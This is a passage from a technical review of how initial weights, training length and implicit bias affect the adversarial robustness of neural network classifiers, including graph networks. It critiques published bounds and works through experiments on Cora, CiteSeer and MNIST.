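The growth comes from using the triangle inequality twice in step 2. The derivation treats the weights as if they were as far from W* as their norms allow, and as if every update pointed directly away from zero. Neither is true when gradient descent converges.

The simplest loss that meets the assumptions is a quadratic in one weight, ½L(w − w*)². Each update moves the weight a fraction ηL of the remaining distance to w*. If the weight starts at 1, w* is 2 and ηL is 0.01, the first update moves the weight to 1.01, while the inequality allows up to 1.03. After 300 updates, the weight is 1.95 and the inequality allows up to 57. The table shows the products for two layers that both behave this way.

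| Updates | Actual product of norms | Sharper limit | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 37 | 4 × 10⁶¹ |
| 300 | 3.8 | 3,300 | 10¹⁸² |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 4 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁶⁰³ |

The actual product levels off at 4, while both bounds grow indefinitely. The bounds therefore become less informative as the network approaches W*, although their derivation assumes that the network converges to W*.

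Ennadir and colleagues write that more epochs loosen the bound, "resulting in increased adversarial vulnerability", and that this proves a trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. This does not follow, because a loose bound on the output change means only that the theorem cannot rule out a large change. The network may still be robust, just as an input without a certificate may still be safe.

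The theorem does give a useful guarantee early in training. After ten updates in the example, the sharper limit is 1.7 for a starting norm of 1 and 0.6 for a starting norm of 0.5. A network that starts with small weights and trains briefly cannot be very sensitive to its input, though it may not have learned much either. After 300 updates, the limits are about 3,300 and 2,300, which are too loose to be useful for a network whose actual product is near 4.

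Khromov and Singh also found independently that sensitivity increases during training. In a fully connected network with 256 units per hidden layer, the steepest slope at the training examples grew by a factor of 63 and the product of norms by a factor of 66. With 65,536 units per layer, the factors were 40 and 10. The same pattern appeared with a squared loss, so it was not specific to cross-entropy, which rewards ever larger logits.

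These measurements support part of what Ennadir and colleagues claim about training length, but they are evidence against a lasting effect of the starting weights. Sensitivity levelled off late in training, whereas the theorem's limit keeps growing. Khromov and Singh also conclude that the final sensitivity outweighs the sensitivity at the start. They derive a limit that grows in proportion to the number of updates if the gradients stay bounded, but acknowledge that it is only an upper limit. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still calls the evolution of Lipschitz continuity during training an open problem.

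### Larger output changes need not change decisions

Even an exact formula for adversarial risk would not determine how robust a classifier is, because the risk measures how much the output changes, not whether the classifier makes mistakes. For example, multiplying all the logits by 4 makes the risk four times as large but leaves every decision the same.

The output change matters only relative to the margin. Suppose training raises the product of norms from 1 to 4 and a typical margin from 0.1 to 2. The largest possible output change per unit of perturbation is then four times as large, but the margin is 20 times as large, so the guaranteed safe distance is five times as large. If the margin had grown less than fourfold, the safe distance would have shrunk. The theorem does not include the margin, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

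Ennadir and colleagues also derive a version of the bound for initial weights drawn from a normal distribution. It rises with the distribution's mean and variance, which supports the advice to start with small weights. They add that a very small variance could harm clean accuracy, so robustness has to be balanced against accuracy. The theorem does not show where that balance lies, because it does not measure how well the network classifies.

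### How the final weights depend on the start

The formula treats ‖W₀‖ and ‖W*‖ as separate quantities, but changing ‖W₀‖ may also change ‖W*‖, because W* is the minimum that gradient descent reaches, and that can depend on W₀.

The initial weights can determine which minimum gradient descent reaches. For example, a network with two layers of one weight each, a and b, maps an input x to abx. If its loss is ½(ab − 1)², gradient descent with small steps goes to a = b = 1 when both weights start at 0.5, and to a = b = −1 when both start at −0.5. This network computes the same function at both minima, so it is equally robust at both. A larger network can compute different functions at different minima, with different slopes and margins.

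For a network that has converged, the relevant product is the product of the final norms, and the starting weights matter only through their effect on W*. The theorem does not specify that effect. Smaller starting weights could lead to a minimum with smaller, larger or identical norms, and the formula would still be valid.

The same network shows a gap in the proof. Step 1 bounds a layer's gradient by that layer's distance from its final value, but the gradient also depends on the other layers. Suppose training ends at a = b = 1 and the current weights are a = 1 and b = 2. The first weight is at its final value, so step 1 implies that its gradient is zero, but the actual gradient is (ab − 1) × b = 2. Treating all the layers as one long vector of weights repairs the argument, but the bound then depends on the combined size of all the starting weights, not on each layer's norm separately.

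### Strongly convex losses

Ennadir and colleagues also consider a case in which the starting weights lose their influence. A loss is μ-strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. It then has a single minimum, and gradient descent approaches it from any starting point. Their Lemma 7 gives

**γ = ε × the product over all layers of ((1 − μ/L)ᵗ ‖W₀‖ + 2‖W*‖)**

If μ/L is 0.01, the factor in front of ‖W₀‖ is about 0.05 after 300 updates. The bound in the two-layer example is then about 16, compared with 3,300 without strong convexity. It would approach 4 if the last line of the proof did not replace ‖W*‖ with 2‖W*‖.

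The decay in the lemma requires a learning rate of 1/L, the largest that the assumptions allow. With a smaller learning rate η, the decay factor after t updates is (1 − ημ)ᵗ. If ηL and μ/L are both 0.01, as in the examples above, this factor is still 0.97 after 300 updates.

With this correction, the lemma describes what should happen when training can end at only one point: the starting weights affect how long the network takes to get there, but not where it finishes. Ennadir and colleagues take this as a reason to want convex losses, but the loss of a multi-layer network is not convex in its weights, even when it is convex in the network's outputs, as cross-entropy is. For example, the loss ½(ab − 1)², with weights a and b, is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at their midpoint, (0, 0). A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both endpoints.

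Ordinary multi-layer networks therefore fall outside the lemma. They also need not behave as Theorem 6 suggests, because the growth in its bound comes from the inequalities, not from the lack of convexity. A network's loss can have many minima, and training can still converge to one with modest weight norms.

### Attacks on graphs

The main theorems are about graph convolutional networks, in which each layer averages the features of neighbouring nodes before multiplying them by a weight matrix. Ennadir and colleagues analyse two kinds of attack separately.

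If the attacker changes the nodes' features, the bound is the one for ordinary deep networks multiplied by a factor that depends on the graph. This factor counts the paths along which a change at one node can spread to others, weighted by the number of neighbours at each step.

If the attacker adds or deletes edges, the altered graph affects the averaging in every layer. The limit then contains the product of norms, P, twice. It is ε × P × ‖X‖ × (1 + KP), where K is the number of layers and ‖X‖ is the size of the feature matrix. In the two-layer example, P × (1 + KP) is 36 when P is 4, but about 22 million when the sharper limit of 3,300 is used for P.

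Ennadir and colleagues conclude that initialisation matters more for attacks on edges than for attacks on features. This is plausible because an altered edge disturbs every layer, while altered features enter only at the first. But they base the conclusion on a comparison of two upper bounds, either of which could be far above the true value.

The paper's bound for another design, the graph isomorphism network, is even less informative. It multiplies the product of norms by the sum of the attack budget ε and a term that depends on the number of layers, the size of the features and the largest number of neighbours of any node. This term does not shrink with ε, so even when ε is zero and the attacker cannot change anything, the bound is positive and grows with the number of epochs.

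Ennadir and colleagues report experiments in which attacks on graph networks succeed more often when the initial weights have a larger variance, and robust accuracy falls after a certain number of epochs. Both findings agree with the direction of the theorems, but they are separate evidence and would stand even if the theorems were uninformative.

### Depth and average robustness

Zhu and colleagues approach initialisation differently. They study average robustness and ask how it changes with the depth and width of the network. Their measure, perturbation stability, is

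**P = E ‖J(x)(x̂ − x)‖**

Here J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and x̂ is a random point within distance ε of x. The average is over inputs, perturbations and random starting weights. Despite the measure's name, a higher value means a less stable network.

In an untrained network, each hidden layer multiplies the mean squares of a signal and of a perturbation by the same factor, mβ²/2, where m is the width and β² is the variance of the weights. This factor is ½ under LeCun initialisation and 1 under He initialisation. In a ten-layer network, the eight middle layers therefore shrink the typical length of a perturbation by a factor of 16 under LeCun and leave it unchanged under He.

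To extend this calculation to trained networks, Zhu and colleagues assume lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values, and add a term for this small movement. The table gives their upper bounds on P/ε, without constant factors. K is the number of layers, m the width, d the number of inputs and o the number of outputs.

| Initialisation | Upper limit on P/ε | Stated effect of depth |
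|---|---|---|
| LeCun | (√(K³m/d) × e^(−m/K³) + √(o/d)) × (1/√2)^(K−2) | Helps, exponentially |
| He | √(K³m/d) × e^(−m/K³) + √(o/d) | Hurts, polynomially |
| NTK | √(K³m/o) × e^(−m/K³) + 1 | Hurts, polynomially |

The NTK scheme is named after the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of very wide networks. It sets the variance of the initial weights to 2/m in every layer except the last, where the variance is 1/o. Its middle layers preserve the length of a perturbation, as they do under He initialisation.

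The stated effects of depth need some qualification, because when the width is much larger than K³, the exponential term is negligible and the He and NTK limits do not depend on depth. For MNIST, with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the formulas give the following values.

| Layers | He, width 1,024 | LeCun, width 1,024 | He, width 16,384 | LeCun, width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
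| 6 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 13 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.007 |

The formulas omit constants, so only the pattern is meaningful, and the width at which the pattern changes is uncertain. In the wider network, depth lowers the LeCun limit and does not affect the He limit. In the narrower network, depth raises both limits over this range, and the LeCun limit starts to fall only beyond about 12 layers.

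A loose upper bound can also suggest the wrong trend. Zhu and colleagues derived a bound that rises with network width at first, then falls and settles at a constant. When they converted two 2021 bounds for the same initialisation to their own measure, both grew at least as fast as the square root of the width. This growth suggested that wider networks are less robust, but the apparent harm from great width came from the looseness of the earlier bounds.

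Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384, then measured perturbation stability directly. Stability rose with depth under He initialisation and fell with depth under LeCun initialisation, as they had predicted. As width increased, it rose and then fell. Convolutional networks showed larger differences between depths, and NTK initialisation gave curves similar to those for He initialisation, except in two-layer networks.

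The researchers also derived a bound for two-layer networks with much smaller starting weights, which move a long way during training. In this setting, perturbation stability was lower than under lazy training and improved with width. But changing the variance of the starting weights made less difference than the formula predicted, and they suggest that the bound may not be tight. The bound also covers only the early part of training.

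These experiments do not test training length. Zhu and colleagues used 50 epochs for most networks because loss and accuracy hardly changed between epochs 50 and 200 in two trial networks. They do not report whether perturbation stability also stayed the same.

The apparent advantage of depth under LeCun initialisation comes with a weaker signal. In an untrained network, the signal and the perturbation shrink by the same factor, so the output change becomes smaller only in absolute terms. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the fading signal makes deep networks hard to train and describe a trade-off between robustness and ease of training. Perturbation stability does not reflect this drawback because it ignores whether the outputs are correct, so a network that gives the same output for every input gets a perfect score of zero.

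### Random perturbations and worst-case attacks

Zhu and colleagues defend the average by arguing that a Lipschitz constant describes only the most extreme case and is a poor summary of the dataset as a whole. The objection is fair, since a single unusual input can determine the constant. Averaging over inputs is reasonable, and robust accuracy does the same. But the measure also averages over perturbations, so it does not account for an attacker, who would choose the most damaging one.

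For a single-output network that is nearly linear around an input, the worst perturbation within a given budget changes the output about 35 times as much as a random one does on average if there are 784 inputs, and about 70 times as much for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. This ratio depends only on the number of inputs, so in this special case ranking networks by their average output change gives the same order as ranking them by their worst-case change at a typical input.

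When networks have several outputs, perturbation stability can rank their adversarial robustness wrongly. Suppose network A has ten outputs and responds equally strongly to perturbations in ten different directions, with a slope of 1 in each. Network B responds in only one direction, with a slope of √10, or about 3.2. A random perturbation causes the same mean squared change in both networks, and B scores about 18% better on perturbation stability. Yet an attacker who finds B's sensitive direction can change its output about 3.2 times as much as A's with a perturbation of the same size.

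Perturbation stability is also limited by its linear approximation. It uses the slopes at the original input, but an attacker with a realistic perturbation budget can move to a region where the slopes are different. An initialisation scheme could therefore make a network less sensitive to random noise without improving its accuracy under attack, which Zhu and colleagues did not measure.

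## Theory: when a trained network keeps traces of its starting weights

In two-layer networks, researchers can often calculate how much of the starting weights remains after training. This depends mainly on how far the weights move and which directions the training data cover. Upper limits on the size of the trained weights do not show how much remains.

### Lazy training and feature learning

If training changes a network's weights only slightly, from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, its output is close to

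**f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Δ · g(x)**

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the start. Training is lazy when this approximation holds throughout. The starting weights then keep their influence in two ways: the untrained network's output, f(x; θ₀), is still part of the sum, and g(x) stays the same while Δ changes. In feature learning, the weights move far enough to alter what the hidden units respond to, and the approximation breaks down.

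A wide network can fit its data without moving any weight far, because many small changes add up. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study the two-layer network

**f(x) = (1/√m) × the sum over all hidden units of a × ReLU(w · x)**

with m hidden units. Each output weight a stays at +1 or −1, and each weight vector w starts as d independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They count the network as lazy if no weight vector has moved further than C₀/√m from its start, where C₀ is a constant.

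Suppose d is 784, m is 100,000 and C₀ is 10. Each weight vector starts with a length of about 28, and training moves it by at most 0.03, or 0.1%. For an input of length 1, the output typically starts with a magnitude of around 0.7, and training can change it by up to 10. Training can therefore reverse the network's decisions while leaving every hidden unit almost unchanged.

### Adversarial examples in random networks

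A lazy network can be vulnerable to small perturbations for the same reason as a random one. A single linear unit, w · x, with d inputs and standard normal weights illustrates the reason. If the input has length 1, the output is typically about 1 in size, but its gradient with respect to the input is w, which has length about √d. A perturbation of length 1/√d along w is therefore enough to change the sign of the output. With 784 inputs, this is 3.6% of the input's length.

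Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that small l2 perturbations fool random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. In 2021, Bubeck and colleagues showed that a single gradient step is enough to find such a perturbation in random two-layer networks, and Bartlett and colleagues extended this to deeper ones. But Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi point out in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) that trained networks are not random, so these proofs explain only why a network is vulnerable before training.

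Wang and colleagues showed that lazy training does not remove the vulnerability. For a given input of length 1, one gradient step of length about 1/√d changes the network's decision with high probability. This holds simultaneously for every network in the lazy region, however it was trained, so adversarial training cannot help while the weights stay in that region.

The theorem requires the width to be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24), where d is the number of input coordinates. If that constant is 1, a width can satisfy both conditions only when d is at least about three million. The researchers' experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for networks of ordinary size.

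They trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, shrinking the images to vary d between 25 and 784. They stopped training if the weights left the lazy region. Every network had a test error below 1%. The smallest perturbation that changed a decision was roughly proportional to 1/√d, as the theorem predicts, and it grew when they allowed the weights to move further.

In a second experiment, they trained against PGD and pulled the weights back into the permitted region after every step. With 784 inputs and a perturbation budget of 0.2, robust accuracy was near zero when the region let the weight vectors move clearly less than 25/√m, but PGD found no adversarial examples when they could move slightly further.

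For a network with 1,000 hidden units, this threshold is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's initial length. Such small movements can matter because training coordinates them. The random initial hidden units give the output a gradient of length about 20 with respect to the input. If half the units are active and each moves by 0.79 against this gradient, together they reduce its length by about 12. The experiment covered only two easily separated digits and one kind of attack, but it suggests that a network can lose the weakness caused by its initial weights without those weights changing much.

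### How much sensitivity comes from the start

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, tried to separate the sensitivity that comes from the start from the sensitivity that the task itself requires. Their measure is the average squared length of the gradient with respect to the input:

**S(f)² = E ‖∇f(x)‖²**

For a small l2 budget δ, an attacker can change the output by at most about δ‖∇f(x)‖, so the average squared worst-case change is approximately δ²S(f)². Unlike the perturbation stability of Zhu and colleagues, this measure averages over inputs but lets the attacker choose the worst direction for each one. It still measures changes in the output rather than mistakes.

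The analysis covers regression, where the network must predict a number, with unlimited training data. The inputs are standard normal, and the target is the quadratic function xᵀBx plus a constant, where B is a fixed matrix. The network's score is S(f)² divided by the same quantity for the target, so a network with a score of 1 is exactly as sensitive as the target.

In the fully trained case, the hidden units square their inputs, and training adjusts all their weights. Gradient descent then converges to the best approximation of B that m hidden units can represent. If the eigenvalues of B are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, in order of size, the score converges to

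**(λ₁² + … + λₘ²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)**

and the test error, as a share of the error from always predicting zero, converges to 1 minus this score. With 450 equal eigenvalues and 225 hidden units, both are one half. With at least 450 hidden units, the score is 1 and the error is zero. The starting weights do not appear in either formula, so full training leaves no trace of them.

Training can still raise or lower sensitivity. When the hidden weights start with variance 1/d, the untrained network has a score of about 1/‖B‖², where ‖B‖² is the sum of the squared entries of B. According to Dohmatob and Bietti's comparison, full training raises sensitivity if ‖B‖² is above roughly 1 and lowers it if ‖B‖² is below that.

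For lazy training, they report that the starting function adds its own sensitivity to that of the trained part without affecting test error. This would raise a wide network's score from 1 to about 2 if ‖B‖² is 1, and to about 101 if ‖B‖² is 0.01, where the starting function is large compared with the target. They report that simulations with 450 inputs match their formulas.

However, the claims about sensitivity and test error cannot both hold for a network trained to its optimum. In the linearised model, halving every starting weight vector makes the part of the output added by training exactly cancel the starting function. The best achievable function and its sensitivity are therefore the same with or without the starting term. A wide network with zero test error must compute the target itself, which has a score of 1. Extra sensitivity could remain if training stopped before the cancellation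 was complete, but the test error would also be higher. A real network might well stop short of halving its weights, because that change is too large for lazy training.

A result in the paper's appendix avoids this problem. It covers training only the output weights, with a penalty on how far they move from their starting values as a stand-in for stopping early. With any positive penalty, the random starting values worsen both test error and robustness. Their contribution disappears as the penalty approaches zero, which corresponds to training to the optimum. As the penalty becomes infinite, only the untrained function remains. In this setting, the starting values have a lasting effect only if training is too short or too constrained to remove it.

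### Directions the training data never reach

Without weight decay, longer training cannot change starting weights that receive no gradient. Suppose one pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights attached to this pixel always have a zero gradient and keep their random starting values. They have no effect on images in which the pixel is black, but they can affect the network's output if an attacker brightens it.

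Melamed and colleagues extended this idea from single pixels to every direction that the data do not cover. They assume that the training inputs lie in a linear subspace P of the d-dimensional input space, leaving ℓ directions orthogonal to P. Their network is

**N(x) = the sum over all hidden units of u × ReLU(w · x)**

where each output weight u stays at +1/√m or −1/√m. Each coordinate of w starts with mean zero and variance β², and the standard choice in their paper is β² = 1/d. Training adjusts only the weight vectors w, using the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes.

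The mechanism has four steps:

1. For a training input x, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is a multiple of x if the unit is active, and zero otherwise.
2. Every update to w therefore lies in P. If w = p + q, where p lies in P and q is orthogonal to it, training changes p and leaves q at its starting value.
3. For any input in P, q · x is zero, so q has no effect on the output. Neither the training loss nor clean accuracy on such inputs can reveal it.
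4. If an attacker adds a perturbation z orthogonal to P, the input to each hidden unit changes by q · z, which depends only on the random start.

The output's gradient in the orthogonal directions is the sum of u × q over the active units. Each q has a length of about β√ℓ. The vectors point in random directions, so if k of the m units are active, their sum has a length of about β√(kℓ/m). Theorem 6.1 makes this precise:

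**length of the orthogonal gradient ≤ β√(2kℓ/m)**

This upper limit holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), and a matching lower limit is half as large. For digit images with 784 pixels that lie in a 32-dimensional subspace, ℓ is 784 − 32 = 752. If half the units are active and β² is 1/784, the gradient orthogonal to the subspace has a length between 0.49 and 0.98. Neither limit includes the number of training steps.

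Hidden units can switch on or off as the input moves, so a large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation explicitly. For an input with a positive output, they add the vectors q of the units with negative output weights and subtract those of the units with positive output weights. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so moving in this direction raises the input to the negative units and lowers the input to the positive ones. A long enough move changes the sign of the output. The same direction works for every input in P, but is reversed when the output is negative.

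The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). With 784 inputs and ℓ = 752, the network can have at most three hidden units if the logarithm is natural. The researchers call the condition a technical limitation of their proof and report similar effects in experiments with deeper networks. The gradient limits hold without this condition.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

The limits are proportional to β, so halving the standard deviation of the starting weights halves the range in which the orthogonal gradient must lie. Smaller starting weights help because training rebuilds the useful components inside P, which restores the margin, but never rebuilds the orthogonal components. In the opening example, shrinking all the weights of the finished linear classifier did not help, because the margin shrank along with the attack's effect.

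Melamed and colleagues suggest β = 1/(d√2), which limits the orthogonal gradient to 1/√d. With 784 inputs, this reduces the standard deviation from 0.036 to 0.0009 and the limit on the gradient to 0.036. If the gradient stayed constant, an attacker would need an orthogonal perturbation of length at least 28 to change the output by 1, which is about as long as the input if its coordinates are about 1 in size.

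They also propose L2 regularisation, which adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss and, with plain gradient descent, is the same as weight decay. The orthogonal components have no other gradient, so after T steps at learning rate η the remaining share is

**(1 − ηλ)ᵀ**

With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.005, each step multiplies the components by 0.9995, so about 61% of their original size remains after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 10,000. Without weight decay, they don't shrink at all. Longer training therefore reduces these components, but only because of weight decay. In contrast, the norm-product bounds of Ennadir and colleagues, which omit weight decay, grow with every epoch.

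The experiments support the link between starting scale and robustness. The researchers trained three-layer networks after dividing the first layer's starting weights by various factors, then used PGD to measure how far 200 points had to move before the network changed its decision. One dataset consisted of random points in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and the other of MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. As the theory predicts, smaller starting weights increased the distance for attacks orthogonal to the data and for unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference to attacks inside the data subspace.

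Real images satisfy the assumption only approximately. Melamed and colleagues report that 95% of the variance lies in 153 of MNIST's 784 directions and 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072. The data still vary a little in the other directions, so the weights along them may receive small gradients instead of none. Training could then gradually change the orthogonal components even without weight decay, and the theorem does not give the rate. The researchers leave open the case of data on a curved surface, where the orthogonal directions differ from place to place.

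### The limit of very long training

The orthogonal components can also lose influence without shrinking if the other weights grow. Larger margins always lower the logistic loss, so in theory the other weights can grow without limit, and the fixed components' share of the total approaches zero.

Two teams, Lyu and Li and then Ji and Telgarsky, described where this process leads. Their result applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. Two-layer ReLU networks have this property, so the overall size of their weights does not affect their decisions. The result concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is small enough, the direction of the weights converges to a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

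**minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y × f(x; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example**

Here y is the label of x, either +1 or −1. This is margin maximisation, because finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of 1 is equivalent to finding the largest margin for weights of a given size. A KKT point is a solution of the first-order conditions. It need not be the best solution, or even better than its neighbours. Implicit bias is the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

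A network can take an extremely long time to approach this limit. The slope of the logistic loss is about e⁻¹⁰ at a margin of 10 and e⁻²⁰ at a margin of 20. If only the first layer trains, at a constant learning rate, reaching a margin of 20 takes roughly 22,000 times as long as reaching 10. Starting weights can therefore still matter in any practical run, even if their relative contribution would vanish after infinite training.

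### Why larger margins can reduce robustness

For a linear classifier, maximising the margin also maximises the distance that an l2 attacker must move an input. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that this need not be true of a two-layer network. The margin problem measures the size of all the weights, while robustness depends on how the output changes around an input.

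Their example works as follows with 100 inputs. There are 100 training points, each with the value 10 in its own coordinate and zero elsewhere, and half belong to each class. A network can classify them with one hidden unit per point in at least two ways:

| | Robust network | Network with smaller weights |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each hidden weight vector | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bias of each hidden unit | −1 | 0 |
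| Margin at every training point | 1 | 1 |
| Input to the other units at a training point | −1 | 0 |
| Effect of small perturbations | Cannot change the decision below length 5 | One of length 2.83 takes the output from 1 to −1 |

In the robust network, a training point activates only its own unit, and the others are far from activating. In the network with smaller weights, all the other units are exactly at their activation threshold, so an attacker can activate 50 of them by adding 0.4 to each of the 50 coordinates that belong to the opposite class. Each of these units lowers the output by 0.04, and together they lower it by 2. With 10,000 inputs, the robust network would withstand perturbations up to length 50, while a perturbation of length 2.83 would still fool the network with smaller weights.

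The main theorem covers all KKT points. It assumes that the training inputs have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, that there are few enough of them, and that each class makes up at least a fixed share c. If n is the number of examples, the same perturbation, up to its sign, changes the network's decision on every training example, and its length is at most a constant times

**√(d / (c²n))**

Vardi and colleagues also prove that a robust network exists for the same data and withstands perturbations proportional to √d. The gap between its robustness and the trained network's widens as n grows within the permitted range. This conclusion holds whatever the starting weights, provided that training fits all the examples, because every KKT point has the weakness.

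Their experiments used larger datasets than the theorem allows, with five random seeds for each setting. A single direction still changed the decision on all the points near the minimum margin, which made up at least 92% of the training set. The perturbations were much shorter than √d, and varying the width from 100 to 8,000 had almost no effect. To get close to the limit, the researchers raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. With the exponential loss they used, this requires a margin of at least 69 on every example, far more than people usually aim for in cross-entropy training.

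*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends these results from training points to new test inputs. The data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d, and each cluster has a single label. Given enough examples from each cluster, every network at a KKT point classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. But one fixed perturbation, added for one class and subtracted for the other, changes the decision on nearly all of them. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the share of clusters with the less common label. Another two-layer network for the same data withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

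The robust network has one hidden unit for each cluster, so near any input it responds to changes in only one cluster's direction. Frei and colleagues show that networks at KKT points respond to changes in all k directions, much as a linear classifier does. Small movements in each of these directions therefore add up to a large change in the output.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

If the number of clusters stays fixed while the number of inputs, d, grows, the perturbation in the theorem of Frei and colleagues and the perturbation that the robust network can withstand are both proportional to √d, so the theorem no longer shows a gap between them. The theorem also sets a strict requirement for how well separated the clusters must be. With 784 inputs, exactly orthogonal centres and a standard deviation of only 1/28 around each centre, its conditions allow just two clusters. The result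 therefore describes what happens as the number of inputs becomes very large, and it gives no numerical prediction for a network trained on MNIST.

Both theorems also require a two-layer ReLU network, an exponential or logistic loss, l2 perturbations and training on unaltered inputs. In those settings, any starting weights that lead to a good fit also lead to the weakness in the limit. In other settings, a training problem might have both robust and non-robust KKT points, and the starting weights could then determine which one the network approaches. Neither theorem describes how robustness changes during training, so they do not show that more epochs steadily reduce it. They are also compatible with delayed robustness, a late rise in robust accuracy that some experiments report.

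Adversarial training changes the problem that the implicit bias acts on. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) analyses linear classifiers trained on worst-case perturbations of data that a linear classifier can separate robustly. Gradient descent approaches the robust separator with the smallest l2 norm, while coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favours the one with the smallest l1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights). The damage from an l-infinity attack is proportional to the l1 norm, so coordinate descent can have an advantage against it.

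The size of this advantage depends on the data and the attack budget ε. Suppose each example has 10,000 coordinates, only four of which are non-zero, and only four coordinates matter for the label. Ignoring constants and a shared factor that depends on the number of examples, the upper bounds on test error are about 12 + 4ε for the l1 solution and 4 + 200ε for the l2 solution. The l2 solution has the smaller bound when ε is zero, but at ε = 0.1 the bounds are about 12 for l1 and 24 for l2. If every coordinate matters for the label but each example still has only a few non-zero coordinates, the l2 solution has the better guarantee even under attack.

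The way a network represents its weights can have a similar effect. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained linear classifiers in which each weight is the difference between two squared parameters. These can represent the same functions as ordinary linear classifiers, but in simulations with l-infinity attacks, gradient descent found solutions whose robustness carried over better to test data. In experiments with deep image classifiers, the researchers found evidence that the choice of training algorithm affected robustness more as the perturbation budget increased.

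## Experiments that change the random initialisation

Theory suggests that larger starting weights can make some networks easier to attack, but it does not predict the size of the effect in practice. In the most direct experiments on this question, Ennadir and colleagues trained graph networks and one image classifier from different random starting weights, kept the other settings the same, and attacked the trained networks.

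### Larger starting weights in graph networks

The main experiments used two citation graphs, in which each node is a research paper and each edge is a citation. The network has to predict each paper's subject. Cora has 2,708 nodes, 5,208 edges, 1,433 features per node and seven classes. CiteSeer has 3,327 nodes, 4,552 edges, 3,703 features per node and six classes. The experiments also used a third dataset, ACM, as a further check.

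Each network had two graph-convolution layers with 16 hidden features, followed by a small fully connected network. The researchers trained each network for 300 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. They repeated every experiment ten times on a fixed split of the data and reported the mean.

The number of edges the attacker could change ranged from 10% to 40% of the graph's total, or roughly 520 to 2,080 edges on Cora. The two main attacks, both based on gradients, were a version of PGD for edges and Mettack, which looks for the changes that do the most damage once a network has trained on the altered graph. The researchers also tried purely random edits and DICE, a simpler method of adding and removing edges.

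They varied the starting weights in three ways:

- They drew weights from a normal distribution and raised its spread σ from 0.1 to 0.9.
- They drew weights uniformly between −β and β, with β from 1 to 4.
- They drew orthogonal matrices and multiplied them by β, again from 1 to 4.

In all three cases, the attacks did more damage when the starting weights were larger, and the difference grew with the attack budget. For the normal distribution, the difference reached 5 to 15 percentage points at budgets of 30% and 40%. Random edits did little damage at any scale, at most about 4 points on CiteSeer.

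These gaps are differences in what Ennadir and colleagues call the success rate, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. This measure can be misleading when clean accuracy varies. If an attack lowers network A's accuracy from 80% to 55% and network B's from 60% to 45%, the success rate is 25 points for A and 15 for B, so B looks more robust even though it makes more mistakes under attack. In these experiments, the measure probably understates the reported effect. If very large starting weights reduced clean accuracy, the attack had less accuracy to remove, yet the success rate still rose.

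A bigger limitation is that most of the starting weights were far larger than those normally used. For the first layer on Cora, Xavier initialisation has a standard deviation of about 0.037. The table compares this value with the ranges in the experiments, assuming σ is a standard deviation.

| Starting weights | Range tested | Standard deviation, first layer on Cora | Relative to Xavier |
|---|---|---|---|
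| Normal | σ from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 2.7 to 24 times |
| Uniform | β from 1 to 4 | 0.58 to 2.3 | 16 to 62 times |
| Orthogonal | β from 1 to 4 | 0.026 to 0.11 | 0.7 to 2.8 times |

Ennadir and colleagues call σ the variance parameter. If it is a variance, the normal distributions were 9 to 26 times as wide as Xavier's. Either way, the normal and uniform experiments mainly show the effect of starting a network with weights that are much too large. The orthogonal experiments are more relevant to ordinary practice.

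The compared networks may also have been at different stages of training. All trained for 300 epochs, but a network whose starting weights are 20 times too large begins with very different losses and gradients. In the same paper, accuracy under attack rises and then falls during training. Two initialisations could therefore reach the same peak at different epochs and still show a gap at epoch 300. Plotting training loss, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack over time for each scale would help to separate these explanations.

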